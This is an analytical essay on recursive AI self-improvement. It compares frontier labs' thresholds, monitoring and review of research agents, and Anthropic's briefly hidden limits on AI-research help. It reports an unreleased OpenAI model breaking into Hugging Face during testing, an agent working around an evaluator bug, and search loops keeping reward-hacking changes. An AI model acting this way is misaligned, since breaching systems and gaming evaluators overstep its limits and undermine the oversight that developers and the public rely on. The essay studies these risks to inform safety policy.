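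OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. It is Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The sign of this is either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or new generations of models being developed in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI has to tighten security at High, and at Critical it has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

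In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it was still using the levels in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and launched them anyway, so a Critical rating does not always prevent a launch.

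Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets separate levels for models that speed up AI research and models that can replace the researchers. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends stricter protection against theft of the model's weights at the automation level than at the acceleration level. It expects acceleration to come from models combined with workflows, so someone who stole only the weights would get less of the benefit.

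The companies also measure speed against different periods. Anthropic's threshold is double the 2018–2024 pace, OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace, and Google DeepMind gives no number. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast uses a third baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already 30% faster than the 2018–2024 average, the current pace would be 2.6 times that average, which exceeds Anthropic's threshold. But if AI caused only 80% of the speed-up since the baseline period, as METR guesses, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is below the threshold. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities.

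### Would a tuning loop cross them?

| Threshold | What it depends on | Would a loop like autoresearch cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of progress | Speed | Only if AI's gains, including those from tuning, add up to a doubling |
| OpenAI High: an engineer's assistant for every researcher | Researcher equivalence | No, it does only part of an engineer's job |
| OpenAI Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Autonomy and ability | No, people choose the question and the test |
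| OpenAI Critical: five times the 2024 pace | Speed | Only if such gains sustain that pace for months |
| Google DeepMind acceleration: progress well above historical rates | Speed | Only if the gains are substantial |
| Google DeepMind automation: does any research team's work at similar cost | Researcher equivalence, autonomy and cost | No, unless one team that only tunes is enough |

The word "any" makes the last row ambiguous. Google DeepMind presumably means that the AI could replace whichever team one picked. But "any" could also mean "at least one", in which case an agent that replaced a small group of kernel engineers would require the strictest security in the framework.

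Google's AlphaEvolve meets half of the definition of the acceleration level, because Google used it to speed up the training of Gemini, but the 1% it saved is not a substantial acceleration. Many such savings could together count as one, because the speed thresholds don't depend on how a company achieves its gains. Tuning takes up only a small part of research time, so the labour that tuning agents save can't meet the thresholds by itself, but this limit doesn't apply to the efficiency gains the agents find.

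A speed threshold also gives a late warning, and OpenAI calls its own threshold a lagging indicator. If each generation takes four weeks and "several months" means four, the company will have built about four generations before it can be sure it has crossed the threshold. The arrival of a superhuman research scientist is meant to be the early warning, but it is hard to recognise. Claude was already superhuman at speeding up a small training program while its developers still chose the experiments. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should state its criterion if it means something other than such narrow performance.

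The same critique points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that framework, similarly criticises the company for relying on internal judgement. A vague threshold matters more when the company that interprets it is also the one that would have to slow down if it were crossed.

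### Routine development or recursion?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy non-profit, started a project in 2026 to find better thresholds. It reports broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursion and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

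The institute's definition requires gains to compound, which suggests that autoresearch is routine development. It would become recursive if a company applied the same edits to the model inside its own agents and the next round went better as a result.

This distinction is sensible but hard to use as a warning sign. The institute itself expects recursion to arrive gradually, through many improvements to models, tools and the software that connects agents, so there may be no obvious moment when routine development ends. Testing whether gains compound also takes repeated swap tests, and even one reliable swap test needs dozens of runs.

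Jackson's question about configurations may be more useful in practice. The same model can tune a toy network overnight or rewrite the software that trains its successor, and only the second job might need a person to approve each change. Safeguards based on the model alone would treat both jobs alike, while those based on the configuration can account for what the agent may edit, who scores its work and where its changes end up.

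### Two ways to get the definition wrong

Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some count any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others count only fully autonomous work.

The first of these definitions is too broad to be useful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that counts as self-improvement, the definition was met years ago and can't help anyone decide when to act.

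Defining every automated tuning run as self-improvement would also waste reviewers' time. Suppose a company starts 10,000 runs a month, ten of them deserve a close look, and its reviewers have time for 100. If the definition flags every run and the reviewers choose at random, they will find one of the important runs about every ten months. If written into law, the definition would also cover students tuning an image classifier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants to avoid this by applying safety requirements only to the few laboratories that develop the most capable systems.

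The opposite error is to count only full autonomy as self-improvement. Lehane writes that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it is safe. That commitment alone would let a company automate 99% of its research as long as someone remained nominally in charge. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic happened with people still involved, so it would not count under this definition.

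The main drawback of this definition is that the warning comes too late. By the time it applies, the people who might have noticed a problem have stopped doing the work, and after a year away they may not understand it well enough to resume. Companies would also have an incentive to keep one person signing forms so that the definition doesn't apply. Lehane's proposals partly address this. He says agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, which he calls evidence of "the direction of travel". He wants governments to develop common measures of progress before full autonomy arrives.

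How broadly to define self-improvement depends on what happens when something meets the definition. If the only result is a log entry, a false alarm does little harm and the definition can be broad. Pausing a large training run is expensive and needs stronger evidence. Much of the disagreement over the term comes from expecting one definition to work for both purposes.

### How a narrow search could be dangerous

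A search can be dangerous without being recursive, for example by speeding up AI development. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, transcribed part of a video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock-market listing. In the video, co-founder Tom Brown describes the "compute multipliers" that the company looks for. With a fourfold multiplier, training a given model takes 25 units of computing instead of 100. Brown says these multipliers build on one another, and he expects Claude to find them by itself as the company approaches recursive self-improvement.

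The multipliers can still compound without recursion. An 11% cut in training time, like Karpathy's, speeds up training by a factor of about 1.12. Ten such cuts would speed it up by a factor of about 3.1 if none of them overlapped, even if the same unchanged agent found all ten.

Brown also says that Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Adapting to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. The task is narrow and its result is easy to check, but completing it gives Anthropic access to more chips, and a shortage of chips is one of the main limits on automated research.

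Faster development is a risk if safety work does not keep up. OpenAI's reason for the Critical level is that new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for its existing oversight to find and deal with them. That would be just as true if the speed came from ordinary search.

Agents can also produce more work than people can review. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent-workday takes an hour to review, each person needs about three hours a day to review them all. If the ratio rose tenfold, to 31, that would take 31 hours a day, and a person reviewing for eight hours could check only about a quarter of the work. Agent use can grow quickly. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late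 August.

A search can also make a system less safe because it keeps whatever raises the score, including reward hacking. Suppose an agent tunes the last stage of a model's training to improve its results on programming tasks. One change raises the score by two points but makes the model more willing to help with cyberattacks. If the score doesn't measure that willingness, the loop keeps the change, and every later version builds on it. This can happen even if the loop has no hidden goal and can't improve itself. In AIDE², selection on hidden tests was associated with less reward hacking, so the outcome depends heavily on what the evaluator measures.

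### Are these risks ordinary?

Sceptics reply that none of this is new. Engineers have let tuning programs run overnight for years, and software companies know how to handle large amounts of code. They use automatic tests, limit what a program may access, release changes gradually and keep old versions so they can undo mistakes. *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some critics say the milestone has more to do with automated coding than with impending doom.

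This reply is convincing for small loops. Autoresearch confines its agent to one file, and the model it trains is too weak to harm anyone.

For larger systems, the reply depends on companies using these controls. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was an ordinary mistake that required no form of recursion. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on all its more capable models. The monitoring samples every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

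Monitoring made the risk manageable, but it adds about 20% to the computing required, and a company in a close race will be tempted to skip it for models it considers harmless. Half an hour is also a long time for a fast loop, since an autoresearch agent can finish six experiments in that time.

OpenAI no longer treats this kind of training as routine. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

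Recursion does make these controls harder to maintain, because when each improver builds the next, engineers may be checking a system whose mistakes they have never seen. With an improver that stays the same, they can learn its typical mistakes once and design their checks around them. Ordinary controls can still work under recursion, but companies have to retest them after each change to the improver, possibly with less time in each round.

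### Anthropic's hidden limits

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict AI research by its own customers. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic said it would make Claude less effective at developing frontier language models because recent models can accelerate their own development. Its examples of such work included software for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

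Users would not be able to see these limits. When Claude detected a request about biology or cyberattacks, it could openly switch the user to a different model. For requests about AI development, Anthropic would instead weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about three requests in 10,000, from fewer than one organisation in 1,000.

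The policy classified work by subject, which is a poor guide to whether the work is recursive or dangerous. A student learning how to split training between two machines asks much the same questions as an engineer at a rival company. A company could also have an agent do harmless-looking tuning on a small model and then apply the changes to a large one, as Karpathy did on a modest scale.

Hidden limits also prevent outside researchers from assessing a model. If a tuning agent stops finding improvements, they can't tell whether it has reached the limit of its abilities or Anthropic has weakened it. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

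Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In posts that Willison reproduces, Howard proposes that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he writes, and no company gets too far ahead. Anthropic had done the reverse by keeping its best model for its own research and weakening it for others. Howard does not want to slow AI down, but he argues that a company that does should restrict itself first.

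Howard's rule would not stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and a rival uses that model to build one that scores 101. The rival is now the leader and has to stop using its own model, but the old leader is allowed to use it to build one that scores 102. The frontier advances each time one company overtakes another. The rule would prevent the leader from using its own model to build a successor, which is the loop people worry about most, but a similar loop could run through several companies. It would also give companies a reason to keep their best models secret so that they never officially lead.

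His charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. If Claude's ability to speed up AI development is dangerous, it is probably most dangerous at Anthropic, which has the strongest version, the most computing power and the staff who know it best. A defender could reply that Anthropic can monitor its own researchers but not a stranger on the internet. That justifies trusting Anthropic only if its monitoring is good, and outsiders have seen little of the evidence.

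Willison reports that Anthropic "walked back this policy" after widespread outrage among researchers. Some limits seem to have remained, at least for a while, since Kirgis and colleagues still cited them in July as their reason for not testing Claude Fable 5.

### What an assessor could measure

An assessor could measure four things that bear directly on the danger, instead of deciding whether a system counts as self-improving. Three systems that people have called self-improving differ on these measures.

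| Measure | Autoresearch | AIDE², main run | AI development at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | 11% less training time after a two-day run | Grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 in eight days | About twice the earlier pace |
| Human review | After the run | After the run | Continuous, but code arrives faster than people can check it |
| Control of the evaluator | The agent may not edit it | Mostly fixed, though an agent worked around a bug in it | People choose the tests, and Claude judges some of them |
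| Improver gain | None, the agent stays the same | None, AIDE-human stays the same | Newer models tune far better, but AI's part in this is unclear |

To measure the rate of progress, an assessor has to choose the tests and the baseline period before seeing the results, and separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra chips and staff. Much of the evidence is held inside the companies. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to use its own record of accelerating research to judge whether it has reached the framework's thresholds. An outside assessor would need to see the same record.

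The simplest measure of human review is the share of agents' changes that a person examines before they take effect, but this share can be high even if reviewers approve everything in ten seconds. A better measure is the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch. If they examine a quarter of all changes and notice 60% of the faults in them, they stop only 15% of all faults. One goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop", and this test would show whether their involvement still makes a difference.

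Control of the evaluator is the easiest to check. The assessor can list every file and service that affects the score and see which ones the agent can change. They can then compare the loop's own scores with its results on a test the loop has never used. If the loop's own scores rise much faster than those results, as they did in A-Evolve-Training's third round, that should trigger a review, whether or not anyone would call the loop recursive.

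Improver gain takes the most resources to measure, but companies already collect some of the evidence. Anthropic's test, in which each new model speeds up the same small training program, is close to a swap test if the models had equal budgets. Newer models were much better at improving that program, but the results don't show that the older models caused this gain, because people, data and additional chips also went into the newer ones. A company could test this by training two small successors with the same amount of computing, one using only the changes that people proposed and the other also using the agents' changes, and then having both tune the same program.
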